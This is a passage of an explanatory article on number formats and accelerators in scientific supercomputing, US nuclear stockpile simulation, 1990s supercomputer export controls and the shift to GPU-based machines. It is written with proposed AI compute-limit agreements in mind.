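# AI accelerators in scientific supercomputing and nuclear stockpile simulation

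## Number formats, accelerators and the two kinds of computing

An accelerator is a chip that does many arithmetic operations in parallel, alongside or in place of a computer's general-purpose processor (CPU). Most accelerators are graphics processors (GPUs) or their descendants. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images, but the same parallel arithmetic suits artificial intelligence and scientific simulation, in which a program calculates step by step how a physical system changes. Most of the largest scientific supercomputers now depend on accelerators. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, runs models of climate and materials. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, mainly supports stockpile stewardship, the US programme that maintains and certifies nuclear weapons without explosive tests. Both machines can also train AI models.

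A compute agreement is a proposed international agreement to limit or monitor the computing used for AI, usually above a set threshold. Proposed thresholds range from about 10^22 to 10^26 operations, where an operation is one addition or multiplication. There is interest in a science exemption, which would leave scientific computing outside the limits or monitoring, because drafters who worry about advanced AI have no reason to slow weather forecasting or cancer research, and weapons laboratories would be unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors.

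If the same chips do both jobs, it is unclear what such an exemption would cover. It could apply to a type of chip, a number format, a program, a machine or an owner. The number format initially seems the natural choice because scientists have long computed with 64-bit numbers, while AI developers mostly use 16 bits or fewer.

### How a chip stores a number

A floating-point number is scientific notation in base 2. It has a sign bit, an exponent that sets the scale, and a mantissa that holds the significant digits. Carson (2026), in *Balancing Inexactness in Mixed Precision Matrix Computations*, writes its value as

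(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − offset) × 1.mantissa

where the offset is a constant that lets the exponent field stand for negative powers as well as positive ones. The number 6.5, for example, is 1.625 × 2^2, and in binary its mantissa is 101 followed by zeros. More exponent bits widen the range of a format, and more mantissa bits pack its numbers closer together. Most results fall between two numbers that the format can hold, so the chip rounds to the nearer one. Within the format's normal range, the relative error of a single rounding never exceeds a fixed bound, the unit roundoff.

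The bit counts and rounding errors in the table follow Karp, Stanly and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of lower floating-point precision on scale-resolving numerical simulations of turbulence*. The ranges of FP64, FP32 and FP16 come from Gao and Harms (2023), in *Half precision wave simulation*, and the upper limits of the 8-bit floating-point formats come from the catalogue *Golden Ruler* (2026).

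| Format | Bits | Exponent / mantissa bits | Decimal digits, roughly | Range of positive values | Unit roundoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 (double precision) | 64 | 11 / 52 | 16 | 2.2 × 10^-308 to 1.8 × 10^308 | 1.1 × 10^-16 |
| FP32 (single precision) | 32 | 8 / 23 | 7 | 1.2 × 10^-38 to 3.4 × 10^38 | 6 × 10^-8 |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 / 7 | 2 | 1.2 × 10^-38 to 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.004 |
| FP16 (half precision) | 16 | 5 / 10 | 3 | 0.00006 to 65,504 | 0.0005 |
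| FP8, version E4M3 | 8 | 4 / 3 | 1 | 0.016 to 448 | 0.06 |
| FP8, version E5M2 | 8 | 5 / 2 | 1 | 0.00006 to 57,344 | 0.125 |
| INT8 | 8 | none | 2 | whole numbers, −128 to 127 | none within the range |

BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits but divide them differently between exponent and fraction. BF16 keeps the eight exponent bits of FP32 and therefore its full range. *Mixed-precision finite element kernels and assembly* (2024) notes that FP16 has a smaller rounding error but a narrower range. FP16's range is too narrow for some everyday physical quantities. Gao and Harms point out that the bulk modulus of water, a measure of its stiffness, is 2.25 × 10^9 pascals, far beyond the largest FP16 number.

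Rounding can cause an error in a sum as small as 2,048 + 1. In FP64 the answer is 2,049. In FP16 the nearest values are 2,048 and 2,050, and because 2,049 is exactly halfway between them, the standard rule for ties rounds it to 2,048. The error is only about one part in two thousand, but a program that starts from zero and adds 1 five thousand times will get 5,000 in FP64 and 2,048 in FP16, because every addition after the 2,048th is rounded back to 2,048.

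### Why simulations and neural networks differ

A simulation that moves forward in time computes a small change at each step and adds it to the current temperature, pressure or velocity. The finer the time step, the smaller the change, and in low precision a change that is too small relative to the current value is lost to rounding. Numerical analysts call this stagnation. *Effects of round-to-nearest and stochastic rounding in the numerical solution* (2020), a study of the heat equation, found that stagnation in low precision set in as the time step shrank, so refining the simulation made it worse when it should have improved it.

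Gao and Harms, at Argonne National Laboratory, simulated sound waves from a single source on a 600-by-600 grid for 60,000 steps in FP64, FP32 and FP16. The equations conserve energy, so the total should stay constant once the source has died away. It did in FP64 and FP32, but in FP16 the waves developed spurious oscillations and the system lost energy. Gao and Harms traced the fault to the additions that update the solution, which are a minority of the arithmetic. They fixed it by storing the digits lost in each addition and restoring them at the next step, after which the FP16 run agreed closely with the others. Low precision can therefore work in a long simulation, provided someone first finds the operations that cause the error.

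FP64 makes that search unnecessary in most cases. Carson notes that many standard guarantees of accuracy hold only while n × u stays below 1, where n is the size of the problem (in a sum, the number of terms) and u is the unit roundoff. The product reaches 1 at n = 2,048 in FP16 and at about 9 × 10^15 in FP64. These are worst cases, and Carson adds that probabilistic arguments can often replace n with its square root. Even in the worst case, a million successive roundings add up to a relative error of around 10^-10 in FP64, compared with 6% in FP32. *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (Agullo, Anzt and colleagues, 2026) describes FP64 as a safety margin that has often let developers ignore rounding altogether.

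It is less clear how much of that margin science needs. Karp and colleagues simulated four kinds of fluid flow with four different programs and found no significant discrepancy between FP32 and FP64. Turbulence is chaotic, so two runs drift apart in any format, and researchers mostly want averages. Even so, Karp and colleagues think that specialists in the most detailed flow simulations are sceptical about giving up FP64. Everyone else relies on those simulations for reference results, and each one tends to use up the available computing budget, leaving little for a trial in lower precision. The finding also concerns FP32, which is much more precise than the formats AI mostly uses.

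A neural network is a large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in matrices. Training means running examples through the network, measuring the error, and adjusting the weights to reduce it, many thousands of times. Inference means running the finished network to get an answer. In *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications*, Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues (2024) observe that models keep high accuracy at reduced precision in both training and inference. Part of the reason is that no law of physics fixes the value of any one weight. Each training step is also already noisy, because it uses a small random sample of the data, and later steps can correct the errors of earlier ones. By contrast, energy that a simulated wave loses to numerical error at step 1,000 is missing from every later step.

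Training can also stagnate, since a small change to a large weight can vanish just as the 1 did above. Developers therefore often keep a master copy of the weights in FP32 and do most of the multiplication in a smaller format. They also use different formats for different quantities. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) recommends E4M3 for weights and for the intermediate values inside the network, and the wider-range E5M2 for gradients, the numbers that set the direction and size of each change to the weights.

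### Matrix units

Nearly all the arithmetic in a large neural network is matrix multiplication, and chip designers have built a special circuit for it. This matrix unit, which Nvidia calls a tensor core, multiplies two small blocks of numbers and adds the products to a running total in a single instruction. The inputs are usually in a narrow format and the total in a wider one. Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura (2026), in *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization*, use units that take INT8 inputs and add in 32-bit integers, or take FP8 inputs and add in FP32. The wider total guards against the failure in the small sum above. E4M3 can hold every whole number from −16 to 16, so the product of two such numbers is at most 256, and FP32 can add 65,536 of those products without rounding. FP64 emulation, which obtains double-precision results from many low-precision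 operations, relies on exact sums of this kind.

Small formats are fast because the size of a multiplier circuit grows roughly with the square of the mantissa's length, so one FP64 multiplier takes up about as much space as twenty FP16 multipliers. Dongarra and colleagues list the speeds of Nvidia's H200, a chip of the generation before Blackwell. In FP64, its ordinary circuits do 33.5 trillion operations per second and its matrix units 67 trillion. In FP16, the ordinary circuits do 134 trillion and the matrix units 989 trillion. The chip is therefore about fifteen times faster at AI's arithmetic than at traditional scientific arithmetic, even when both use the matrix units.

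### Compute-bound and memory-bound work

Such figures assume that numbers arrive as fast as the chip can process them. The H200 can read 4.8 trillion bytes per second from its memory, or 0.6 trillion FP64 numbers. To keep the chip's FP64 matrix units busy, a program must do about 110 operations for each number it fetches. Programs that do at least this many are compute-bound, meaning that the chip's arithmetic speed limits them, while programs that do fewer are memory-bound and leave the arithmetic circuits idle part of the time.

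High Performance Linpack (HPL), the standard supercomputer benchmark and the basis of the twice-yearly TOP500 ranking, is compute-bound. It solves a large system of linear equations in which every unknown can appear in every equation. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* specifies the method and requires, to leading order, (2/3)n^3 double-precision operations for n equations. It prohibits emulating floating-point arithmetic with integers, or solving in lower precision and then refining the answer. A machine that reaches 10^18 operations per second under these rules is an exascale machine.

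Many simulations instead use matrices that are almost all zeros. In a climate model, for example, a cell of air interacts directly only with its neighbours. The program therefore does little with each number before it needs the next. A second benchmark, HPCG, imitates this pattern. According to HPCG Benchmark's *HPCG, HPL, STREAMS*, doubling the problem size in HPL multiplies the arithmetic by eight and the memory traffic by only four, whereas in HPCG the two grow together. TOP500 (2026) lists El Capitan at 1.809 × 10^18 operations per second on HPL and 1.741 × 10^16 on HPCG, just under 1% as much. Accelerators don't explain this gap, because the Chinese machine LineShine, which uses only CPUs and which TOP500 (2026) still ranked first in November, manages 2.198 × 10^18 on HPL and 2.2 × 10^16 on HPCG, also about 1%.

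Extra FP64 circuits don't speed up a memory-bound program, as Agullo and colleagues point out, but smaller number formats do, because more numbers fit through the same memory channel. Karp and colleagues estimate that FP32 could speed up most fluid codes by up to a factor of two. Both AI and science include compute-bound and memory-bound work. Some materials codes are compute-bound, like HPL, and so is the training of large neural networks. A chatbot that writes one word at a time for one user is usually memory-bound, because it has to reread its weights for every word.

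HPL is also a poor guide to what a machine could do for AI. A companion benchmark, HPL-MxP, solves the same kind of problem to the same accuracy but allows mixed precision, with most of the calculation done in a small number format and then corrected in a larger one. Carson reports 16.7 × 10^18 effective operations per second for El Capitan, nine times its HPL result. LineShine, which ranks first on the TOP500, gains a factor of only 3.6 and reaches 7.92 × 10^18, less than half of El Capitan's speed. An agreement that sorted supercomputers by HPL rank would therefore put the two in the wrong order for AI.

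### Operations in total and operations per second

The abbreviation FLOP, for floating-point operation, causes confusion because it is used for both a machine's speed, in operations per second, and the total number of operations in a job. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, and inference takes two per weight for every token the model handles. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is within the range of the proposed thresholds.

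Simulations add up in the same way. Dividing each end of that range by El Capitan's three benchmark speeds gives the time the whole machine would need, running without a break:

| El Capitan's speed on | Time to 10^22 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| HPL-MxP (mixed precision) | 10 minutes | 69 days |
| HPL (double precision, compute-bound) | 92 minutes | 21 months |
| HPCG (double precision, memory-bound) | 6.6 days | 182 years |

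The table counts all operations equally, which favors the small formats. Agullo and colleagues hope the field will stop quoting operations per second without the number format, since a 4-bit operation is so different from a 64-bit one. Even so, a week of memory-bound simulation on El Capitan would exceed 10^22 operations without any AI, so a threshold at that level would need some way to exempt scientific simulations. The same kind of simulation would never come near a threshold of 10^26. Only work that keeps the arithmetic circuits busy for months, whether a neural network or a dense materials calculation, could reach it.

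## 1992 to 2007: simulation replaces nuclear tests, and fast computers come under export control

On 23 September 1992 the United States conducted an underground nuclear test in Nevada, code-named Divider, and then stopped testing. It had carried out more than a thousand tests since 1945. According to Sandia Lab News (2024), the newspaper of Sandia National Laboratories, the country then needed another way to be sure that its nuclear weapons were safe and reliable. Sandia is one of three US nuclear weapons laboratories. The other two, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, design the nuclear explosives.

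President Bill Clinton made the pause a lasting policy in 1995, when he announced that the United States would maintain its arsenal without explosive tests. According to *‘ASCI’ Turns 20; David Turek Offers IBM Retrospective* (Russell, 2015), the two programmes that carried out this policy, stockpile stewardship and the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI), drove much of US supercomputing for some time after. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, but the Senate later voted against ratifying it.

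The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small. It doesn't restrict simulation or experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, so a country that trusts its simulations can keep studying its weapons. Other countries could do the same. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, recalls a 1989 warning by Senator John Glenn that a state could acquire a nuclear arsenal without exploding a device. In the 1990s the US government was therefore buying fast computers to replace testing while trying to keep them away from weapons designers abroad.

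### What a stockpile code calculates

The laboratories keep weapon designs secret, but the general physics in their simulation programs, or codes, has been published. Chemical explosives compress a core of plutonium, called the pit, and start a chain reaction. The energy released then sets off a second stage, which involves fusion. A stockpile code divides the weapon into small cells, gives each one a density, temperature, velocity and material, and calculates how these properties change over many very short time steps.

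Much of the work at each step is hydrodynamics, because metals under such enormous pressure flow like liquids. The code has to conserve mass, momentum and energy as material moves between cells. For mass, the rule is

new density = old density + time step × (mass flowing in per second − mass flowing out per second) / cell volume

A low-precision format loses small changes in this kind of sum. To calculate how hard each cell pushes on its neighbours, the code also needs an equation of state, a formula or table that gives a material's pressure at any density and temperature. Laboratory experiments can reach only some of the relevant conditions, so theory fills in the rest.

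Neutrons and X-rays also carry energy from cell to cell, and following them is called transport. It takes a lot of computation because the code must track the particles' position (three numbers), direction (two) and energy (one). A cube with 100 cells along each edge has a million cells. With 100 directions and 50 energy bands, the neutrons alone require 5 billion values at every step, or 40 billion bytes in FP64.

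Ageing makes the calculation harder. Plutonium decays slowly, which leaves helium in the metal and knocks atoms out of place, while explosives and plastics change chemically. The code needs new material properties for each of these effects. The simulation may also have to be three-dimensional. During the testing era, designers could often assume that a weapon was symmetrical around an axis and simulate a two-dimensional slice, but a crack or a corroded patch breaks the symmetry. Halving the width of the cells gives four times as many cells in two dimensions and eight times as many in three. It usually also requires time steps half as long, so the total arithmetic increases eightfold in two dimensions and sixteenfold in three.

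Little of this mathematics is particular to weapons. A climate model moves air and water between cells under the same conservation laws, and follows sunlight and infrared radiation through the atmosphere. Simulations of exploding stars combine hydrodynamics with nuclear reactions and neutrino transport. Codes for laser fusion, in which a tiny capsule of fuel implodes, are even closer to weapons codes. A climate run may cover a century and a weapons run a fraction of a second, and the material data also differ greatly, but a computer that suits one of these jobs generally suits the others.

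### From simulation to a judgement

Before 1992, designers could adjust uncertain parts of a code until its results matched a test, then check the next design with another test. They can still rule out a code that doesn't reproduce the old measurements, but one that does may rely on adjustments that don't hold for an aged or rebuilt weapon. The laboratories therefore also test parts of the physics separately. In some experiments, they implode a mock-up containing a substitute metal and X-ray it. In subcritical experiments, they use real plutonium in an arrangement that can't sustain a chain reaction.

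In 2001 the three laboratories began to combine this evidence using a framework called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe it as a systematic way to assess the stockpile using simulations, experiments, old test data and expert judgement. Analysts identify the critical stages of a weapon's operation and estimate how far each stage's expected performance lies above the minimum (the margin, M) and how wrong that estimate could be (the uncertainty, U). They compare the two, often as the ratio M/U.

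Suppose, with invented numbers, that one stage must deliver at least 80 units of energy to set off the next, and that the best simulation predicts 100. The margin is 20. To find the uncertainty, analysts run the code many times, varying the uncertain inputs within the limits that experiments allow, and add an allowance for errors in the code itself. If the prediction could be off by 10 units, the ratio of margin to uncertainty (M/U) is 2 and the stage should work. If it could be off by 25, the ratio is 0.8 and the stage might fail. The laboratory could then look for a way to increase the margin or do more experiments to reduce the uncertainty. The laboratories' annual assessments also include a recommendation on whether to resume nuclear testing, according to the National Academies' *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review*.

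QMU requires many simulation runs as well as large ones, which adds to the demand for computing. Its results also depend on which factors analysts think to vary. The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology* called QMU a "sound and valuable framework", but found that the laboratories had not finished identifying the critical performance points and their margins, and that the method still relied on expert judgement. *Nuclear Weapons* (2006), a report by the congressional audit office, GAO, was more critical and concluded that the government needed to refine the approach and manage it more effectively.

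### What ASCI bought

ASCI's stated vision, quoted in HDF Group's *ASCI Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative*, was to move "from nuclear test-based methods to computational-based methods". The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2022), which oversees the weapons laboratories, writes that when the programme began it was "far from certain" that simulation and experiments alone would be enough. ASCI paid for better physics models as well as faster machines.

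NNSA lists the early computers and their speeds. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gives the speed of a later one, White, and Tech Monitor gives the planned speeds of two others, Purple and BlueGene/L. Those two together cost $290 million.

| Machine | Laboratory | Builder | Year | Speed, trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red | Sandia | Intel | 1996 | 1 |
| ASCI Blue Mountain | Los Alamos | Silicon Graphics | 1998 | 3 |
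| ASCI White | Livermore | IBM | 2000 | 10 |
| ASCI Purple | Livermore | IBM | 2005 | 100 |
| BlueGene/L | Livermore | IBM | 2005 | 360 |

Blue Mountain's simulations helped Los Alamos work out how to manufacture new pits for the W88 warhead. The programme's early target was 100 trillion operations per second by 2004. Livermore tied this target to the ageing of the stockpile and the goal of full-scale simulation. El Capitan, the laboratory's present machine, is about 1.8 million times as fast as ASCI Red. Climate research was creating similar demand. When the government ordered Purple, Datamation compared it with NEC's Earth Simulator in Japan, then the world's fastest computer. The Earth Simulator ran at 35 trillion operations per second and was used mainly to model the climate and the Earth's interior.

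None of these machines used accelerators. Most got their speed from thousands of commercial processors working in parallel, and ASCI Red used the same Pentium Pro chips that Intel sold for office workstations. This made the machines affordable, but it also meant that many of the parts in a weapons laboratory's computer were on general sale.

### Rationing computers by speed

The United States and Japan, then the two main builders of supercomputers, had agreed on export safeguards in 1984. Johnston judges that the system worked until the mid to late 1980s, because the machines were large and few, and buyers needed long-term help from the manufacturer. Controls became harder to enforce once smaller computers could reach similar speeds.

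The unit of control for most of the 1990s was MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. The method survives in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), a rule from the Commerce Department office that licenses exports. An exporter began with the rate R at which a processor could carry out operations, in millions per second, and multiplied it by a factor for word length, WL, the number of bits in each number:

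theoretical performance = R × (1/3 + WL/96)

A 64-bit operation counted in full, a 32-bit operation as two-thirds, and a 16-bit operation as half. The exporter took the highest result among the word lengths the processor supported. For a computer with several processors, the fastest counted in full. The rest were discounted by 25% if they shared memory, and the discount could be much larger if they didn't.

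In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports. Sales to Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, while countries such as Iran and North Korea faced a near-total ban. Russia, China, India and about 50 others were in the third tier, where sales to weapons laboratories and military buyers needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS, and sales to civilian buyers needed one only above 7,000.

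The table shows how the limits rose. It draws mainly on *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress. The limits for 1992 and 1994 are general, and the later ones apply to Russia, China and the rest of the third tier.

| Year of change | Licence required above, in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for civilians |
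| July 1999 | 6,500 for military users, 12,300 for civilians |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilians |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all users |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about every year. The government had little choice, because ordinary computers were improving so fast. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) rates a personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip at 408 MTOPS, twice the speed that had defined a supercomputer six years earlier.

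### The machines that reached Russia

In early 1995 IBM began negotiating a sale to Arzamas-16, the laboratory in the closed city of Sarov where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. The Arms Control Association (1998) reports that IBM applied for a licence in February 1996 and that the Commerce Department refused it in October. IBM's Moscow subsidiary then supplied 17 computers of a different model without a licence in late 1996 and early 1997. According to Miller (1998), in the Washington Post, the subsidiary told IBM's headquarters that the computers were for oil field research, but an IBM employee later installed at least 16 of them at the weapons laboratory.

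The Arms Control Association reported that four Silicon Graphics computers, worth $650,000, had gone to Russia's other main weapons laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70, in September 1996. The seller had no licence for these either. Silicon Graphics (1997) said it had understood that the laboratory would use them for environmental research.

Oil companies and environmental scientists did buy such machines, so both explanations were plausible, and nothing in the hardware could disprove either one. IBM and Silicon Graphics also supplied ASCI. The sales became public in January 1997, when Russia's minister of atomic energy announced that his ministry had obtained American supercomputers for its weapons laboratories. The announcement shocked the US government, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Testimony*.

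IBM's subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998, and a judge fined it $8.5 million, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd. Fined $8.5 Million for Illegal Exports* (1998). Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty in 2003 and agreed to pay $1 million in criminal fines and $182,000 in civil fines, the Bureau announced. Russia refused to return the IBM machines. After two years of talks, it agreed to move 16 of them to a new commercial computing centre, also in Sarov, which McLoughlin and Fergusson say opened in October 1999.

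The 1996 rules had made exporters largely responsible for judging their customers. Between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, whether a sale to Russia or China needed a licence depended only on who was buying the computer and why. GAO found that companies had difficulty determining this, particularly in China, where they often lacked information that only the US government had. The government was also checking far fewer sales in advance, with approved licences falling from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

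### Why speed was a poor proxy for use

The 1996 export limits relied heavily on a Stanford University study, *Building on the Basics*, by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart (1995). They argued that a computer becomes uncontrollable when it is small, cheap, easy to upgrade and sold in large numbers through dealers. They thought that about two years after a model goes on open sale, its maker may no longer know where the older units are. They estimated that computers of up to 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable in 1995, and expected that level to reach 7,000 by 1997. Goodman and Wolcott had also written a paper with the head of computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994, in *High-Performance Computing*).

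GAO found that the Stanford study gave no empirical evidence for the claim that these computers were beyond control, and did not assess what particular countries could do with them, although the government had asked for such an assessment. Officials also couldn't explain why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS as the limit for military users when the study put the uncontrollable level at more than twice that.

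Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer returned to the subject in 1998 with *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. They wrote that controls can work only if some important military problems require fast computers, some countries of concern have the skill to tackle those problems, and the computers have features that make control practical.

The Energy Department examined how the first two conditions applied to nuclear weapons. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a companion to the audit of the licensing rules, summarises the findings. How useful a fast computer was depended on how complex the weapon was and, even more, on good test data. China stood to gain most, especially under a test ban. India and Pakistan could make better use of machines rated at 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS after their May 1998 nuclear tests, because they now had measurements to compare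 with their simulations. Russia had so much test experience that faster computers would add less, though they could increase its confidence in its stockpile. A new nuclear state would probably build a simple weapon, for which a personal computer was enough.

Clusters, which are groups of ordinary computers that work on one problem over a network, were making export control less practical. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the limit for Russia and China was 28,000. An Indian research centre on the US list of suspect buyers was advertising its own cluster design. Los Alamos staff told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one, since its owners had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software automated. But a weapons programme could presumably find the staff for this work.

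The limits also had little to do with danger. According to GAO, the government chose 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000 because industry expected ordinary eight-processor computers to reach 26,000 by early 2001. Congress had required a report on every significant military use of computers up to the new limit. The Stanford group's 1998 study had identified 172 such uses, but the President's report covered only 22. A more complete report might not have led to a better limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security reported that US security agencies had concluded in an earlier review that no definitive line separated one level of computing power from another.

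Inspections that showed how exported computers were being used could have made up for some of this, but US officials who visited a machine confirmed only that it was there. Staff at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO in 1998 that it is easy to conceal how a computer is being used, and that the inspectors had no computer-specific training. Experts could find out by examining the machine's internal data, but this would be costly and intrusive. China refused all such visits until June 1998, when it reportedly agreed to allow them. Britain, France and Germany made the checks themselves and passed on the results instead of admitting US inspectors.

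Controls of this kind can still be worthwhile if they buy time, and there is some evidence that these did. American companies dominated the market in 1998, and Japan, Germany and Britain had similar rules, so GAO concluded that Russia, China and India could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS elsewhere without restrictions. The computers those countries built themselves were few and slow, and observers put Russia 3 to 10 years behind the West. Some of that lag was surely due to Russia's economic troubles, which GAO also mentions, and no source separates their effect from that of the controls. The controls also probably gained little time on any particular model of computer, if Goodman and his colleagues were right that control is lost after about two years. McLoughlin and Fergusson record the more modest argument that MTOPS, though imperfect, was better than no benchmark.

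### The change to 64-bit operations

By 2001 GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, had all called for an end to MTOPS. The replacement came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate their export controls, and the United States adopted it in April 2006. Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) counts only additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more:

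APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

Here R is each processor's peak 64-bit speed, in trillions of operations per second, and W is a weight. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose these weights because vector machines performed better on some important applications, and the three-to-one ratio roughly matched the difference it had observed across a range of programs. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), and the new limit was 0.75 WT. A non-vector computer could therefore have a peak speed of 2.5 trillion operations per second before exporting it to most destinations required a licence. A new machine as fast as ASCI Red was in 1996 would have scored about 0.3 WT.

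The bureau said it left out the shorter formats because cheap processors had acquired circuits for sound and video that did many short operations at once. By counting these operations, MTOPS had overstated the scientific ability of ordinary computers by as much as a factor of two. Double precision was a better guide to the work the government cared about, such as weapons simulation. The new rule didn't close the gap that clusters had opened, because exporters were not to add up the performance of processors connected by a local network. The bureau acknowledged that Chinese clusters already on the TOP500 list had influenced the level of the limit.

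The two formulas give very different results for AI chips. The MTOPS word-length factor would count the FP16 speed of Nvidia's H200 at half, or about 495 trillion operations per second, and the formula would use that figure because it is higher than the FP64 speed. APP counts only the FP64 speed, 67 trillion. At the non-vector weight, the chip scores 20 WT, 27 times the 2006 limit. A chip with no 64-bit arithmetic would score zero under APP, even if it trained neural networks quickly. When the United States began to restrict AI chips in the 2020s, it went back to counting short formats.

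## 2008 to 2024: graphics processors take over, and Frontier runs climate, materials and language models

The computers that replaced nuclear testing got their speed from thousands of ordinary CPUs. By 2008 that approach was running into a limit on electric power, and the US laboratories began to add accelerators. The power that a transistor uses as it switches on and off is roughly

power = C × V² × f

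where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch it at a given voltage), V is the voltage and f is the number of switches per second. For decades, engineers who made transistors smaller could also lower the voltage. If they made transistors 30% narrower, twice as many fitted on a chip, C and V each fell by about 30%, and the chip could run 40% faster on the same power. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s, when lower voltages began to make transistors leak too much current. With V fixed, the same step doubles the power. Jain, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Minos*, name the end of Dennard scaling as one of the reasons why supercomputers have turned to accelerators.

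Accelerators save power by using many slow circuits in place of a few fast ones. Two circuits at half speed do as much work as one at full speed, and if the slower pace allows a voltage 20% lower, they use 36% less power. A CPU also uses much of its energy to fetch instructions and predict which ones it will need next, so that a single sequence finishes quickly. A GPU applies each instruction to dozens of numbers at once, so it uses less of this energy per calculation.

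The table shows the main US machines of this period, with speed and power figures from TOP500. Summit's figures are from 2019, after an improved HPL run. "Open science" means outside researchers can apply for time on the machine and publish what they find.

| Machine | Laboratory and main use | Accelerators | HPL speed, 10^15 operations per second | Power, megawatts | Billion operations per second per watt |
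|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadrunner (2008) | Los Alamos, weapons | 12,960 IBM PowerXCell 8i | 1.1 | 2.5 | 0.44 |
| Titan (2012) | Oak Ridge, open science | 18,688 Nvidia K20X | 17.6 | 8.2 | 2.1 |
| Summit (2018) | Oak Ridge, open science | 27,648 Nvidia V100 | 148.6 | 10.1 | 14.7 |
| Sierra (2018) | Livermore, weapons | 17,280 Nvidia V100 | 94.6 | 7.4 | 12.7 |
| Frontier (2022) | Oak Ridge, open science | 37,632 AMD MI250X | 1,102 | 21.1 | 52 |

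Roadrunner was the first computer to pass 10^15 operations per second on HPL. Its accelerator was a version of the Cell processor from Sony's PlayStation 3. The console chip was slow in double precision, so IBM gave the new version better FP64 circuits. Titan reused the cabinets of Jaguar, a CPU-only machine, and ran HPL ten times as fast on about 18% more power. Frontier needed 21 megawatts, while an exascale machine with Roadrunner's efficiency would have needed about 2,250, the output of two large nuclear reactors.

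Smaller transistors account for part of that improvement, and accelerators are no longer the only way to reach such efficiency. Davison (2026) reports in *Chinese debutant is world's most powerful supercomputer* that LineShine, the Chinese machine that leads the TOP500 with CPUs alone, performs 52 billion operations per second per watt. Frontier achieved the same efficiency four years earlier.

HPL also favours accelerators because it is compute-bound. *E3SM C++ Atmosphere Model* (Bertagna, 2023) reports a fairer test, which ran a climate model on Perlmutter, a supercomputer at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Some of Perlmutter's nodes, the separate computers that make it up, have GPUs, while others have only CPUs. The GPU nodes ran the model 5.8 times as fast as the CPU nodes and drew about 1.7 times as much power, so they did roughly 3.5 times as much work per watt. Based on the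 chips' rated power, Bertagna would have expected a GPU node to draw four to eight times as much power as a CPU node, which would have cancelled most or all of the advantage.

### Summit and Sierra

The Energy Department bought Summit for open science and Sierra for stockpile stewardship in a joint procurement called CORAL. Summit had 4,608 nodes, each with two IBM Power9 CPUs and six V100 GPUs, according to *A Performance-Portable Nonhydrostatic Atmospheric Dycore for the Energy Exascale Earth System Model*, by Bertagna, Larkin and colleagues. Sierra had 4,320 nodes, each with the same CPUs and four V100s, connected by the same kind of network. Their HPL speed works out to 5.4 trillion operations per second per GPU for Summit and 5.5 trillion for Sierra.

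An inspector could not have determined from the chips which machine simulated weapons. The relevant differences were who owned each computer, who could log in and what programs it ran. An agreement that exempted Summit by describing its hardware would have exempted Sierra too.

The V100 was also the first Nvidia GPU with tensor cores. It could do up to 7.8 trillion operations per second in FP64, and its tensor cores could do up to 125 trillion in FP16. On paper, Sierra's GPUs could do about 2.2 × 10^18 AI operations per second. The weapons programme got this capacity on the same chips as its FP64 circuits, whether or not it had a use for it at the time. Numerical analysts soon found ways to use matrix units such as tensor cores in scientific solvers.

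### Frontier and how to count its chips

Frontier was the first US exascale machine. In June 2026 it ranked third on the TOP500, with an improved HPL speed of 1.353 × 10^18 operations per second. *A Scalable Real-Time Data Assimilation Framework for Predicting Turbulent Atmosphere Dynamics* (2024) lists 9,408 nodes with four MI250X accelerators each, or 37,632 accelerators in all. Information Age's *Australian researchers win global supercomputing prize* gives 37,888, which is 256 more, or the equivalent of 64 nodes.

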